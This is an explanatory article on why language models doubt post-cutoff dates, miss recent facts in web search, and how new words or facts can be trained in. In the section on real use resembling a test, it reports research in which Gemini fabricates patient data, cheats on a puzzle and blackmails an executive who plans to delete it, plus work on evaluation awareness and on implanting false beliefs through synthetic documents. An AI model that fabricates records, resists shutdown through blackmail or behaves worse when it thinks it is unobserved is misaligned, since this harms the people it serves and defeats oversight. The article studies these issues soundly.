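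The researchers next looked for the responses that affected date confusion. When they mixed Gemini and Olmo responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. They then picked out the 734 prompts (about 7 per cent) for which either response mentioned a date and treated them separately.

| The 734 prompts involving a date | The other 9,266 prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | Date confusion |
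| Removed | Olmo's responses | Little or none |
| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | Little or none |
| Removed | Gemini's responses | Date confusion |

Replacing Gemini's responses to those 734 prompts with another teacher's removed the trait, but deleting them had almost no effect, because deletion doesn't show the model what to do instead. Suppose someone asks the trained model to summarise a sales report dated March 2026, and none of its training examples involved a date. It has to extrapolate from thousands of other responses by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the researchers suggest that these are consistent enough with doubting the date for the trait to return. A replacement gives the model an example of doing such a task without questioning the date.

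The team considered seven hypotheses about why deletion fails and only partly narrowed them down. Some of the remaining responses may contain mild date confusion that the filter missed. The model may also infer what kind of assistant would have written those responses and take on that assistant's other traits. The results count against a third hypothesis, subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated data. That effect depends on the student and teacher starting from the same initial weights, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

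The experiment explains how one Gemini model can pass date confusion to another, but not how the first one acquired it. The researchers also used Olmo's prompts throughout, so they have not shown that replacing the same small share of responses would fix Gemini's own SFT data. They say they still don't know which examples carry the trait after filtering.

Date confusion may not be unique to Gemini either. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post tested two of Google's open Gemma models and found that they also doubted the date, but not much more than a Qwen model did. The test was informal and its prompts are unpublished, but the published comparisons cover only a few model families.

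### Where the first doubts came from

One popular explanation is reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. Many of these tasks take place in artificial settings, such as an invented company with a made-up inbox. After enough of them, a model might treat every unusual situation as another exercise. Gemini's reasoning about "simulated" search results fits this explanation well.

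There is evidence that reinforcement learning makes models more suspicious of tests in general. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed awareness of a test in 1 or 2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.6 per cent for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. In one experiment, his team removed examples that mentioned being tested, then began this training, and the suspicion still increased. He therefore expects such suspicion to appear by default in any modern model trained this way.

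But Gemini 3 Flash had date confusion before it had gone through any reinforcement learning of its own. Similarly, the same Google DeepMind team reported in an earlier post that Gemini models with only pretraining and SFT scored much like the released versions on a range of safety tests. These included a test for awareness of being evaluated, but none for date confusion. In the experiments with swapped responses, the researchers also looked at 2,327 prompts for which a response mentioned a possible simulation. Swapping the responses to those prompts affected date confusion no more than swapping the same number at random would have.

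Reinforcement learning could still have caused the problem indirectly. If it made a model suspicious, and that model then generated the SFT responses for its successor, the successor would be suspicious from the start. The published experiments can't rule this out, because they begin with a teacher model that already treats the date as doubtful.

A second explanation is that developers train models to resist false claims. Attackers hide instructions in web pages and documents to take control of a model, and users sometimes build questions on false assumptions. A model that has only the conversation to judge by can have trouble telling a true report of an unexpected event from a false claim, particularly if the report contradicts what the model learned in training.

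Some failures have nothing to do with a late date, which makes this explanation more plausible. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a language model that labelled a video of a real construction accident as fake because it rated the injury as highly improbable. Another model wrongly classed February 29, 2024, as a nonexistent date, which contributed to its labelling a genuine video as fake. A third had access to outside evidence but treated a lack of supporting reports as proof that a claim was false. This error would be especially harmful with breaking news, which few reports cover in the first hours. However, these cases come from a system built to find fake videos, so they don't show that training against false claims caused Gemini's doubts.

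The third explanation is that models see too few examples in which the present is later than their cutoff. In text collected up to January 2025, a document that looks back on 2026 is almost always a story, a forecast written as if from the future, or a typing error. A model that learned to treat such documents as fiction would usually be right about its training text, but the rule starts to fail after release, when people write ordinary news stories with those dates.

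The verb-tense results give this account some support, since they show that models learn from pretraining where the past ends. Replacing Gemini's date-related responses also worked, which fits the account because the replacements show a model handling dates without difficulty. But a shortage of such examples can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers removed all 734 date-related prompts and used Olmo's responses for the rest, the model had no explicit examples involving dates and still showed little or no date confusion.

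A combination of these explanations may fit the evidence best. Pretraining probably inclines any model to treat later dates as unusual. Whether it then calls a news story fake or accepts that time has passed seems to depend on the responses it imitates in SFT. It is still unknown why Gemini's teachers responded with so much doubt. Researchers could test the second explanation by changing only the date on a news story, and then keeping the date and making the content less plausible.

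### When real use looks like a test

In the published excerpts, Gemini usually reached a sensible answer after doubting the evidence, so the doubt mainly caused delay. The effects could be worse in other tasks. A model editing a newsletter that it takes for fiction might check it for consistency and leave factual errors alone. A model that screens posts for misinformation might remove accurate reports of an attack. Agents, which are models that take actions such as sending emails or changing files, are the greatest concern because they might treat real consequences as imaginary.

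Researchers have often assumed that a model behaves better if it suspects it is being tested. In support, Hobbhahn reports that reducing models' awareness of being tested led to more covert harmful behaviour, and increasing it led to less. If this were always true, date confusion would be fairly harmless, because a model that mistook real use for a test would behave better.

A study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggests that the direction depends on what kind of test the model thinks it's in. The researchers placed Gemini 3.1 Pro in three sets of artificial scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, an agent at a clinic has to complete patient records before an audit but finds that some data is missing. It can report the gap and fail the audit, or make up the data. In another, the agent has to guess a secret number from unreliable hints but could open the file that contains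 it. In the third, the agent can blackmail an executive who is about to delete it.

Another Gemini model read the reasoning and judged whether the agent had noticed that the situation was artificial and whether it had behaved ethically. Noticing made little difference overall, but the agent's behavior varied with what it thought was happening. It behaved better than average when it suspected a trap or a test of its ethics, and worse than average when it thought it was solving a puzzle or taking part in a simulation. In one of the latter cases, it wrote, "Or I can just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation".

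This is a correlation, and the researchers say they have no direct evidence that the perceived situation caused the behaviour. A model already inclined to cheat might call the task a puzzle to justify the cheating. According to one of the researchers, though, Gemini stops behaving unethically in these scenarios when it is told that it is in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. That suggests that the model's view of its situation has at least some effect. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably avoided unethical actions in the same scenarios.

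The excerpts from February 2026 look more like the study's two harmful categories than its two harmless ones, although the study did not involve date confusion and Gemini was right that its scenarios were artificial. In the excerpts, Gemini's reasoning described real search results as a fictional scenario, a request for a forecast, or a test of how well it could handle information from the future, but not as a test of its ethics. If an agent at a real clinic read patient records dated 2027 and decided they were sample data, it would have less reason to avoid inventing a blood pressure reading to fill a gap.

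One result suggests that the risks are partly separate. In the experiments with swapped training responses, the team also measured how often the model resorted to blackmail. That behaviour depended on about 540 prompts for which a response involved role-play, but swapping the responses to those prompts had no special effect on date confusion. A developer who fixed one of these traits might therefore still have to deal with the other.

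Date confusion also complicates safety testing. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used sets of evaluation software and found that none fixes the date that a model's template inserts. They also collected prompts that had succeeded in getting a small Llama model to produce harmful content. Switching to another date between 2024 and 2026 made 15 to 32 per cent of these prompts fail. Most of this variation is probably arbitrary and not a sign that the model doubts the date. Even so, a developer who repeats a safety test a year after release may get a different result from the same model and questions. If the model also has date confusion, the later date could make the whole test look less real to it.

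## Does web search solve the problem?

Web search can supply definitions of new words and reports of recent events, but a model may not use the right page even when it is in the context. Gemini, for example, sometimes treated its own search results as simulated. Several steps before the page reaches the context can also fail.

### How small failure rates add up

Suppose a user asks a model with a search tool to define "lensfish", the invented verb for advertising a flat with wide-angle photographs. The model must complete five steps to answer from the web. The success rates in this table are invented, and each assumes the earlier steps succeeded.

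| Step | A way to fail | Success rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a search is needed | The model guesses from "fisheye lens" | 90% | 90% |
| Wording the query | It searches for "lens fish" and gets aquarium photographs | 95% | 86% |
| Finding a page that explains the word | The only glossary entry is a joke | 80% | 68% |
| Believing the page over memory | It decides the page has misspelled "catfish" | 95% | 65% |
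| Reading the page correctly | It takes the word to mean any misleading advert | 95% | 62% |

Each step works at least 80 per cent of the time, but the model gets the right meaning from the web only 62 per cent of the time. Even if every step worked 95 per cent of the time, that figure would rise only to 77 per cent. Real systems can do better than these estimates, because a model can try a second query if the first is poor, or guess the meaning correctly without a search.

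The step most likely to fail also depends on the question. When a famous footballer changes clubs, thousands of pages name the new club, so the main danger is that the model relies on an older page that names the previous one. For a word coined last month, it may be hard to find any page at all.

### Deciding whether to search

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. A few hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked four AI services why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. It used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers.

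According to the excerpts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and social media. Perplexity also denied the capture and described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". Claude first cited its training cutoff, then searched and corrected itself. Gemini answered correctly.

*Wired* said the wrong answers were expected because the ChatGPT version it used had a training cutoff in September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). When the centre asked the same question on January 5, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the centre concluded that the system is inconsistent about when it searches.

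Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, reports getting a correct answer a couple of hours after *Wired*'s test and assumes that OpenAI had patched the problem. The system may instead have made a different decision the second time. Some failures continued. On January 5, Republic World (2026) asked four chatbots about the capture and found that most, but not all, were accurate.

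Searching costs money and slows the answer, so companies use automatic routing to decide which questions need it. They don't disclose how this works. CJR suggests the system may wrongly treat the training data as sufficient. That would be an easy mistake with the Maduro question, since its names and words were all familiar. A Perplexity spokesperson gave *Wired* another reason, saying that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which apparently led it to spend less computation on the answer.

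Models usually search the web when a question clearly needs it. In a study by Kale, cited in *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026), four models did so for 87.5 to 93.9 per cent of such questions. Models probably search less often when nothing in the question looks recent, as when an old word is used in a new sense.

### Finding the right page

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of breaking news a month after *Wired*'s, reported in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. For two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, about details in that day's BBC stories. With search on, Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 per cent right, GPT-5 got 85.0 per cent and the older GPT-4o mini got 69.0 per cent. Turning search off lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points.

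These scores are probably higher than users would see. The prompts included the date, which makes the need for a search more obvious than it was in *Wired*'s question. In a later check, removing the answer options lowered accuracy by about 16 points on average.

Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 39 per cent, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 33 per cent, it had answered from a related page that gave different details. For example, one question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7 per cent, but a chatbot used a figure of 10 to 12 per cent from an English page. Only 8 per cent of the errors, or about 1 per cent of all answers, came from the chatbot overriding the retrieved evidence with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. All three models agreed on the cause of only about half of the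 errors, so these shares are rough.

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, averaging 79 per cent compared with 89 to 91 per cent in the other languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. New slang in a language with few well-indexed pages would probably cause the same problem, because a search could return an English page about something else with a similar name.

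The chatbots also struggled when a question contained a mistake. When Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of a set of English questions, the accuracy of four leading models fell from 88–96 per cent to 19–70 per cent. Grok 4 did best, although it flagged only 59 per cent of the false premises. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) explains that Grok 4's search often found the correct facts anyway. People who only half understand a new word are likely to make this kind of mistake in their questions.

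### When pages disagree

In the BBC test, chatbots nearly always answered correctly once they found the right page. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that harder questions cause trouble after that step. They gave 13 models 144 questions from three existing benchmarks, including FreshQA, an early test of questions whose answers change over time. GPT-5.4 got 69.4 per cent of the FreshQA questions right from memory and 85.7 per cent with search. On SealQA, whose writers revised each question until leading models failed, the best score with search was 56.2 per cent.

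The researchers traced the errors of the two best models and found that conflicting evidence was the most common problem. The models had often retrieved everything they needed but then relied on a misleading page. The two studies probably had different results because they used different kinds of questions. A detail from this morning's news has few older versions, while a question about who holds a record may have had several correct answers over the years.

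Hu and colleagues use the record for Album of the Year awards as an example. According to an old page, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea are tied with four wins each, which was true until early 2024. According to a newer page, Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists. That is true, but it answers a narrower question, so a model that always relies on the newest page would get the record wrong.

To measure the effect of such pages, the researchers gave models fixed sets of documents instead of a live search. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 mini.

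| Pages supplied alongside the correct ones | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| The same mix plus fabricated claims and old claims with new dates | 43.1% |
| The same mix with all web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

The models relied heavily on where a page seemed to come from. Swapping the web addresses of correct and false pages, without changing their text, lowered accuracy by 23.6 points. In the test with outdated pages, swapping the dates lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Trusting a reputable source is usually sensible, but the fake pages had addresses that were easy to distrust, such as "totally-real-news.info", and a careful deceiver would use a more believable one.

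### When memory disagrees with the page

Walters and colleagues studied 225 facts that had changed since February 16, 2026, after the training cutoffs of the models they tested. In August, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had replaced him on March 1. Luna searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an outdated article. The query may have contributed to the error, because it contained the old answer and so favoured old pages.

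Such errors were not typical. With its normal search tool, Luna gave the current answer to 93.5 per cent of the plain questions it answered, compared with 23.3 per cent on open questions without search. But in 53.6 per cent of its searches, it read only the snippets, the short extracts in a list of results. In tests of seven model setups with identical search results, 6.4 per cent of answers based only on snippets were out of date, compared with 1.3 per cent when the model had opened and cited a page.

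Skipping the page may not cause the errors, since models might open pages more often for easier questions. A second experiment gives better evidence. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, accepted an outdated claim about sport in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the page itself, but in none when the researchers put the page in the prompt. For Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model, the number fell only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so it sometimes kept the old answer even with the correct page in the prompt.

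The researchers then examined three open models layer by layer, using methods that show which words rank highest in a model's internal state at each stage. The prompts concerned footballers who had changed clubs, such as Anthony Gordon, who had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. The page influenced Qwen3 8B even when the model gave the wrong answer. In those cases, the new club typically ranked above the old one for part of the upper layers, but the old club overtook it near the end.

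However, the prompts also included a statement that the player was still at his old club, so the outdated answer had support from the text as well as from the model's memory. Leaving that statement out would show how strongly the model favors its memory over a retrieved page.

A new string such as "lensfish" should cause less conflict of this kind, because the model has no established meaning for it. When a page explains a new sense of an old word, such as "gammon", the model already strongly associates the word with its older meaning.

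### Recognising that the pages don't answer the question

A search sometimes returns relevant pages that don't contain enough information to answer the question. To study this, *NEOQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write 15 fictional news timelines, with articles and questions about them. The events never happened, so a model can't have been trained on reports of them and should need the articles to answer.

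In one timeline, an article reports that a blogger called Selvia Renek wrote an investigative piece that spread under the hashtag #SourcingScandal. In another article, Renek doubts that a certification programme is robust enough. One question is what the #SourcingScandal author doubted about the programme. Without the first article, nothing connects the hashtag to Renek, so the correct choice is "unanswerable".

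GPT-4 Turbo answered 88 per cent of such questions correctly when it had both pieces of information. When one was missing, it chose "unanswerable" only 25.3 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5 32B, the best of seven smaller models, scored 79.4 and 41.7 per cent respectively. When the missing article was the one connecting the two facts, most of the smaller models' errors were answers that the full evidence would have supported. These guesses happened to match the full evidence, but the same habit would lead a model to treat two different people, or two different senses of a word, as the same.

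These models are several generations old, and the fictional setting didn't isolate them completely. Without any articles, and choosing from four options, GPT-4 Turbo still answered 53.6 per cent of the two-part questions correctly, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Glockner and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 Turbo could more easily predict text written by a similar model.

### Looking up new Korean words

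Most tests of web search so far concern facts and events, but Kim and colleagues tested it on new words. They asked three models to define Korean words that had appeared after the models' training cutoffs. The table gives the percentage of exact definitions.

| Model | Words | Word alone | With one sentence | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 53 | 23 | 42 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55 | 11 | 42 | 65 |
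| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46 | 15 | 17 | 52 |

Search helped each model much more than a single sentence did. With search, GPT-5.6 sol defined a larger share of new words than the 57.5 per cent of older words it had defined from memory. Many of the remaining answers were partly right. The share that were wrong or "don't know" was 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 sol, 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 31 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. With so few words, each score could easily be off by 12 points or more.

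Forty-six of the words were too new for all three models. Even with search, no model gave an exact definition for nine of them. For two of those nine, at least one model had given a definition after seeing the word in a single sentence, so an ordinary example can help where search fails. A user who sees a new word in a message may therefore get a better answer by pasting in the whole message, even if the model can search.

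The models also differed in how much they searched. For each request of five words, Claude Sonnet 5 made an average of 5.8 queries, GPT-5.6 sol 3.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 1.8. Gemini can't have looked up most of the words separately, which may partly explain its low score. But GPT-5.6 sol did slightly better than Claude with fewer queries, so more searching didn't always lead to better answers.

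These results may be better than a model would achieve on the newest slang, because the researchers included only words they had found in publicly available sources.

### When the first writer sets the meaning

A new term may appear on only a handful of pages. Whoever writes them can determine what a search finds, and a model may have no independent sources to check them against. By contrast, anyone who publishes a false definition of "umbrella" has to compete with millions of pages that use the word correctly.

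Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, showed how few pages this takes by inventing "bixonimania", a disease that supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people who spend too long at screens. In early 2024, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no other scientists had reviewed), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched.

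The papers contained plenty of warnings. The lead author's name meant "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper stated that it was made up. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*) that she had expected some filter to catch the papers. When she described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested ordinary causes such as allergies, then suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out.

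She presents the experiment mainly as showing how text enters training data, but the timing suggests that search played a large part. The chatbots were repeating the claims within months, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, for example, had a reported training cutoff of December 2023, before the pages existed. If the chatbots answered from snippets, they may never have received the passages that revealed the hoax.

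Human readers then made the false meaning look better supported. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the preprints in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal that later retracted their paper. Until the retraction, a model that preferred reputable sources would have had a peer-reviewed paper to cite for bixonimania. The preprint server has since removed the originals, and a search for the word should now turn up articles about the hoax, so asking a current chatbot about bixonimania would no longer be a fair test.

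When a search returns only one definition of a new word, an honest glossary entry can look the same as a joke or a planted definition. Most new words don't start as hoaxes, and the first page to explain one is often written by someone who uses it. Still, a model could at least tell the user that its definition of "lensfish" comes from a single glossary, so the user knows how little evidence supports it.

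## Can new words and facts be added after training?

A model can use text from a web search only in the conversation where the search took place. To add a new word permanently, a developer has to change the model itself, by training it further or by adding an entry to its vocabulary.

| Method | What the developer supplies | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | A large collection of newer text | Usually all the weights | The network's design and usually its tokens |
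| Fine-tuning on new facts | Questions with answers, or short statements | All the weights, or a small added set | With an added set, the original weights |
| Weight editing | One association, such as a person and a country | Selected weights in a few layers | All other weights |
| Training on synthetic documents | Thousands of generated articles that treat a fact as true | As in fine-tuning | As in fine-tuning |
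| A new word embedding | Examples of answers the word should produce | One new list of numbers | All the original weights |

The small added set usually comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a few million extra numbers alongside them.

Continued pretraining is closest to how a model learned its existing words, because the new text includes people using a word in many situations. Question-and-answer pairs are much easier to produce, but each pair shows the word in only one situation.

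### New facts can damage old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on questions about people, places and works. They classed a fact as unknown if the model got it wrong in all 170 attempts, then varied the share of unknown facts in the training set.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned them, it made more mistakes on other questions, including ones it had previously answered correctly. A simple equation described the trend well:

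accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*,

where *K* and *U* are the shares of the training set made up of familiar and unknown facts that the model has learned. If it learns a set of only familiar facts, the predicted accuracy on new questions is 44.2 per cent. If half the facts are unknown and it learns them all, the figure is 36.4 per cent.

Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, largely because the model hadn't yet learned the unknown facts. Early stopping therefore helps a developer who wants to teach a style of answering, but not one who wants to teach new words.

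*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on newer open models and found a better remedy. In the main test, accuracy on familiar facts left out of training fell from 93 to 78 per cent as the model learned new ones. The researchers then used self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving too far from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the drop to about 2 percentage points, and the model still learned almost as many new facts.

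To find the cause, they also taught the model facts about invented places. The model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan when the invented names looked like real ones, such as "Bergadena" in Greece, but it lost almost nothing when the names were random codes, even after a million new facts. So the new facts were interfering with stored facts about similar names, rather than exhausting the model's capacity. New words might interfere in the same way, since most resemble existing ones, but nobody seems to have tested this. For example, training on "lensfish", the renters' invented verb, could disturb what a model has learned about "catfish".

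The mix of new and familiar facts in the training examples also matters. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used invented biographies to control which facts a model had already learned. When every training example about one attribute, such as a person's university, was new, the model's accuracy on that attribute for familiar people fell by more than half. Even a small number of such examples did serious harm. The model paid less attention to the person's name, and adding a few familiar facts late in training largely corrected this. A developer teaching new slang would therefore probably do better to include some old slang.

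### Stating a fact and using it

Suppose a developer trains a model to answer "What does 'lensfish' mean?" correctly. A renter then asks, "An agent lensfished me. Which rules did he break?" To answer, the model has to connect the word to misleading advertising and then connect misleading advertising to consumer law, but the training covered only the first step.

Models can be fine-tuned to recall new facts, but they are bad at drawing inferences from them. *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (2023) reported this early on for facts about new entities. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, measured the gap between recall and inference in six small open models. They trained the models on pairs of facts, such as that a certain gene is expressed in embryos and that a certain drug targets that gene. The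 models could recall at least 97 per cent of the individual facts, but they correctly answered only 5 to 18 per cent of questions that required combining two facts, such as which drug targets the gene expressed in embryos.

The researchers could sometimes restore the missing step without further training. When they copied a model's internal representation of the first name in the question from one layer to another, accuracy rose to between 18 and 54 per cent. These figures are an upper limit, because the researchers picked the layers that worked best. The improvement still shows that the model had stored the information somewhere that its later steps did not use.

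*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives a more specific explanation. Fine-tuning teaches a model to output a word such as "Japan" when asked for someone's country. To name that country's head of state, the model needs a representation of Japan in its middle layers, where the second step takes place, and fine-tuning hardly changes what is there. The fine-tuned models recalled 97 to 100 per cent of the new facts but answered only about 30 per cent of two-step questions, compared with about half when both facts came from pretraining. Adding a training term that produces the needed representation raised accuracy on two-step questions to between 62 and 71 per cent.

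The result is impressive, but earlier fixes give reason for caution. Dai and colleagues' training method nearly doubled one model's accuracy on chained questions in their tests, but in Shi's comparison it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all three models. Shi's main tests also required models to answer without writing out their reasoning, and a model that first writes "lensfishing is misleading advertising" splits one hard question into two easier ones.

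Giving the model a definition in its context may work better than training on it. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) found that models generally drew more flexible conclusions from information in the context than from the same information in fine-tuning data. Adding such conclusions to the training data narrowed the difference. However, *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) reports that models often fail to carry supplied facts through several steps of reasoning.

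Attitudes are even harder to put in a definition. "An older man with a red face and loud conservative opinions" is a fair definition of the new sense of "gammon", but it leaves out the contempt, who uses the word, and how people react to it. Someone who reads a few hundred posts containing "gammon" picks all of this up. A model trained only on the definition has little to learn it from, and it also keeps everything it learned about "gammon" meaning ham.

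### Belief depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *Believe It or Not* whether facts added after pretraining behave like facts learned during it. They call this belief depth and measure it by whether a model uses an added fact in related tasks, sticks to it when challenged, and represents it internally like a true statement.

Researchers implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Others were subtle technical errors or false versions of events from before or after the training cutoff. The researchers compared three methods: a persuasive system prompt, weight editing with AlphaEdit, and training on 40,000 synthetic documents per fact.

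One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model it had been trained on something false, and had another model argue with it over four turns.

Weight editing did poorly throughout. Prompting worked until someone challenged the claim. Training on documents held up best, and the trained models often defended the false fact with details from the documents. Absurd facts were still fragile. A model could use the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, then call it an error when asked to find mistakes in a text.

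With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions about the fact, but much less well on indirect tasks. This fits the problem with definitions, because repeating one statement exposes a model to few of its consequences.

Facts dated after the cutoff were among the easiest to implant, and simple classifiers trained on the model's internal states couldn't distinguish them from genuine knowledge. New words might be similarly easy to add, since the model has no older information about them to override. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the unmodified model already found many of the implanted facts plausible. The real events were mostly surprising, and the false versions said that they hadn't happened. The trained model also still declined 20 per cent of open questions about these events on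 the grounds that they came after its cutoff, down from 50 per cent before training.

Training a model on documents about a new fact can also make it mention that fact where it is irrelevant. A model trained on synthetic documents containing false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for a neurological disease, sometimes brought up the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Mixing in ordinary web text and marking the synthetic documents with a special prefix reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

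In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid a separate training run for each fact by training one model on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document was preceded by a tag stating the fact, so that the model would accept whatever a developer later put in the tag. On simple questions about facts it hadn't seen in training, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the tag rose from 9 per cent to 86 per cent with 10,000 training facts. The model cited the prompt as its source more often for events after the cutoff than for other facts, which is a failure by the researchers' measure but is probably what a user would want. They also found that training on documents about a single false fact damaged a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. A developer who used this method to teach new words might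 make the model more willing to accept words that don't exist.

### Training a single new word

Neologism learning makes the smallest change in the table. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new token to Google's small Gemma 3 4B model. The token started with the embedding of a neutral word such as "accurate" or "single". They appended "Give me a … answer" to ordinary questions, with the new token in the gap, and paired each question with one answer that showed the concept the token was meant to represent and one that didn't. Training adjusted only the new embedding, to make the first kind of answer more probable. If a prompt doesn't contain the token, the model behaves exactly as before.

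They tested seven simple concepts, using 700 questions for training and 100 others for testing. The last three columns show how much of the gap between ordinary answers and training examples each method closed. A score above 100 per cent means the method overshot the examples.

| Concept | Ordinary answers | Training examples | New word | Model's description of it | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
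| Long | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 787 words | 90 words | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 1.6 out of 10 | 8.5 | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 1.3 out of 10 | 9.1 | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 1.3 out of 10 | 7.6 | 103% | 127% | 24% |

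The new word worked well for every concept except long answers. It also matched or beat the training examples on four of five more complex concepts, such as mentioning islands in an answer. When the researchers trained three words together, the model could often follow combinations of them.

The researchers got the descriptions and synonyms by asking the model what the new word meant, although its training had included no definitions. For the word that produced wrong answers, the model wrote that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". A stronger model condensed the replies to twelve such questions into an instruction, and the researchers replaced the word with that instruction. On average, the instruction closed 83 per cent of the gap, so the descriptions contained information about what the word did.

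Gemma gave some stranger synonyms, such as "lack" for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the word also shortened responses from a larger Google model. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Some of the other suggestions probably reflect the word each new word was copied from, rather than what it was trained to do. The word trained to make the model use "like" often began as a copy of "single", and the model's synonyms for it included "solitary" and "lone", which had almost no effect.

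*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, considers the objection that a longer description could always replace a new word. It replies that descriptions are cumbersome and harder to combine. The results so far favour the objection, at least for simple concepts. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. Each word outperformed LoRA with only 4,096 trained numbers, compared with LoRA's 3.4 million, though the researchers hadn't looked for the best LoRA settings. A written instruction did about as well as the word for short answers and better than the word for child-friendly ones. Using both words at once worked poorly for child-friendliness.

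A word created to control a model also differs from one that people use. Its developer decides what it means, and the examples show how the model should answer, whereas "lensfish" gets its meaning from what renters write about agents. Hewitt and colleagues' model could process its new word as input but not generate it. The method also suits meanings that the frozen network can already express. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) describes a new token's embedding as a recombination of meanings in the existing vocabulary. Such a recombination could express "deceive with wide-angle photographs", but probably not a list of who did what during the scandal behind a word.

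Users will also type "lensfish" as ordinary letters, so software has to replace it, "lensfished" and every misspelling with the new token. For "gammon", the software would have to work out which sense the user meant before choosing a token, which is the problem the new token was meant to solve.

### Why developers release new models instead

Generating the text is cheap. Slocum and colleagues paid $16 to $80 per fact to generate 40,000 documents, and at that rate a thousand new words would cost at most $80,000. But someone first has to notice each word and describe it correctly, and the words keep changing.

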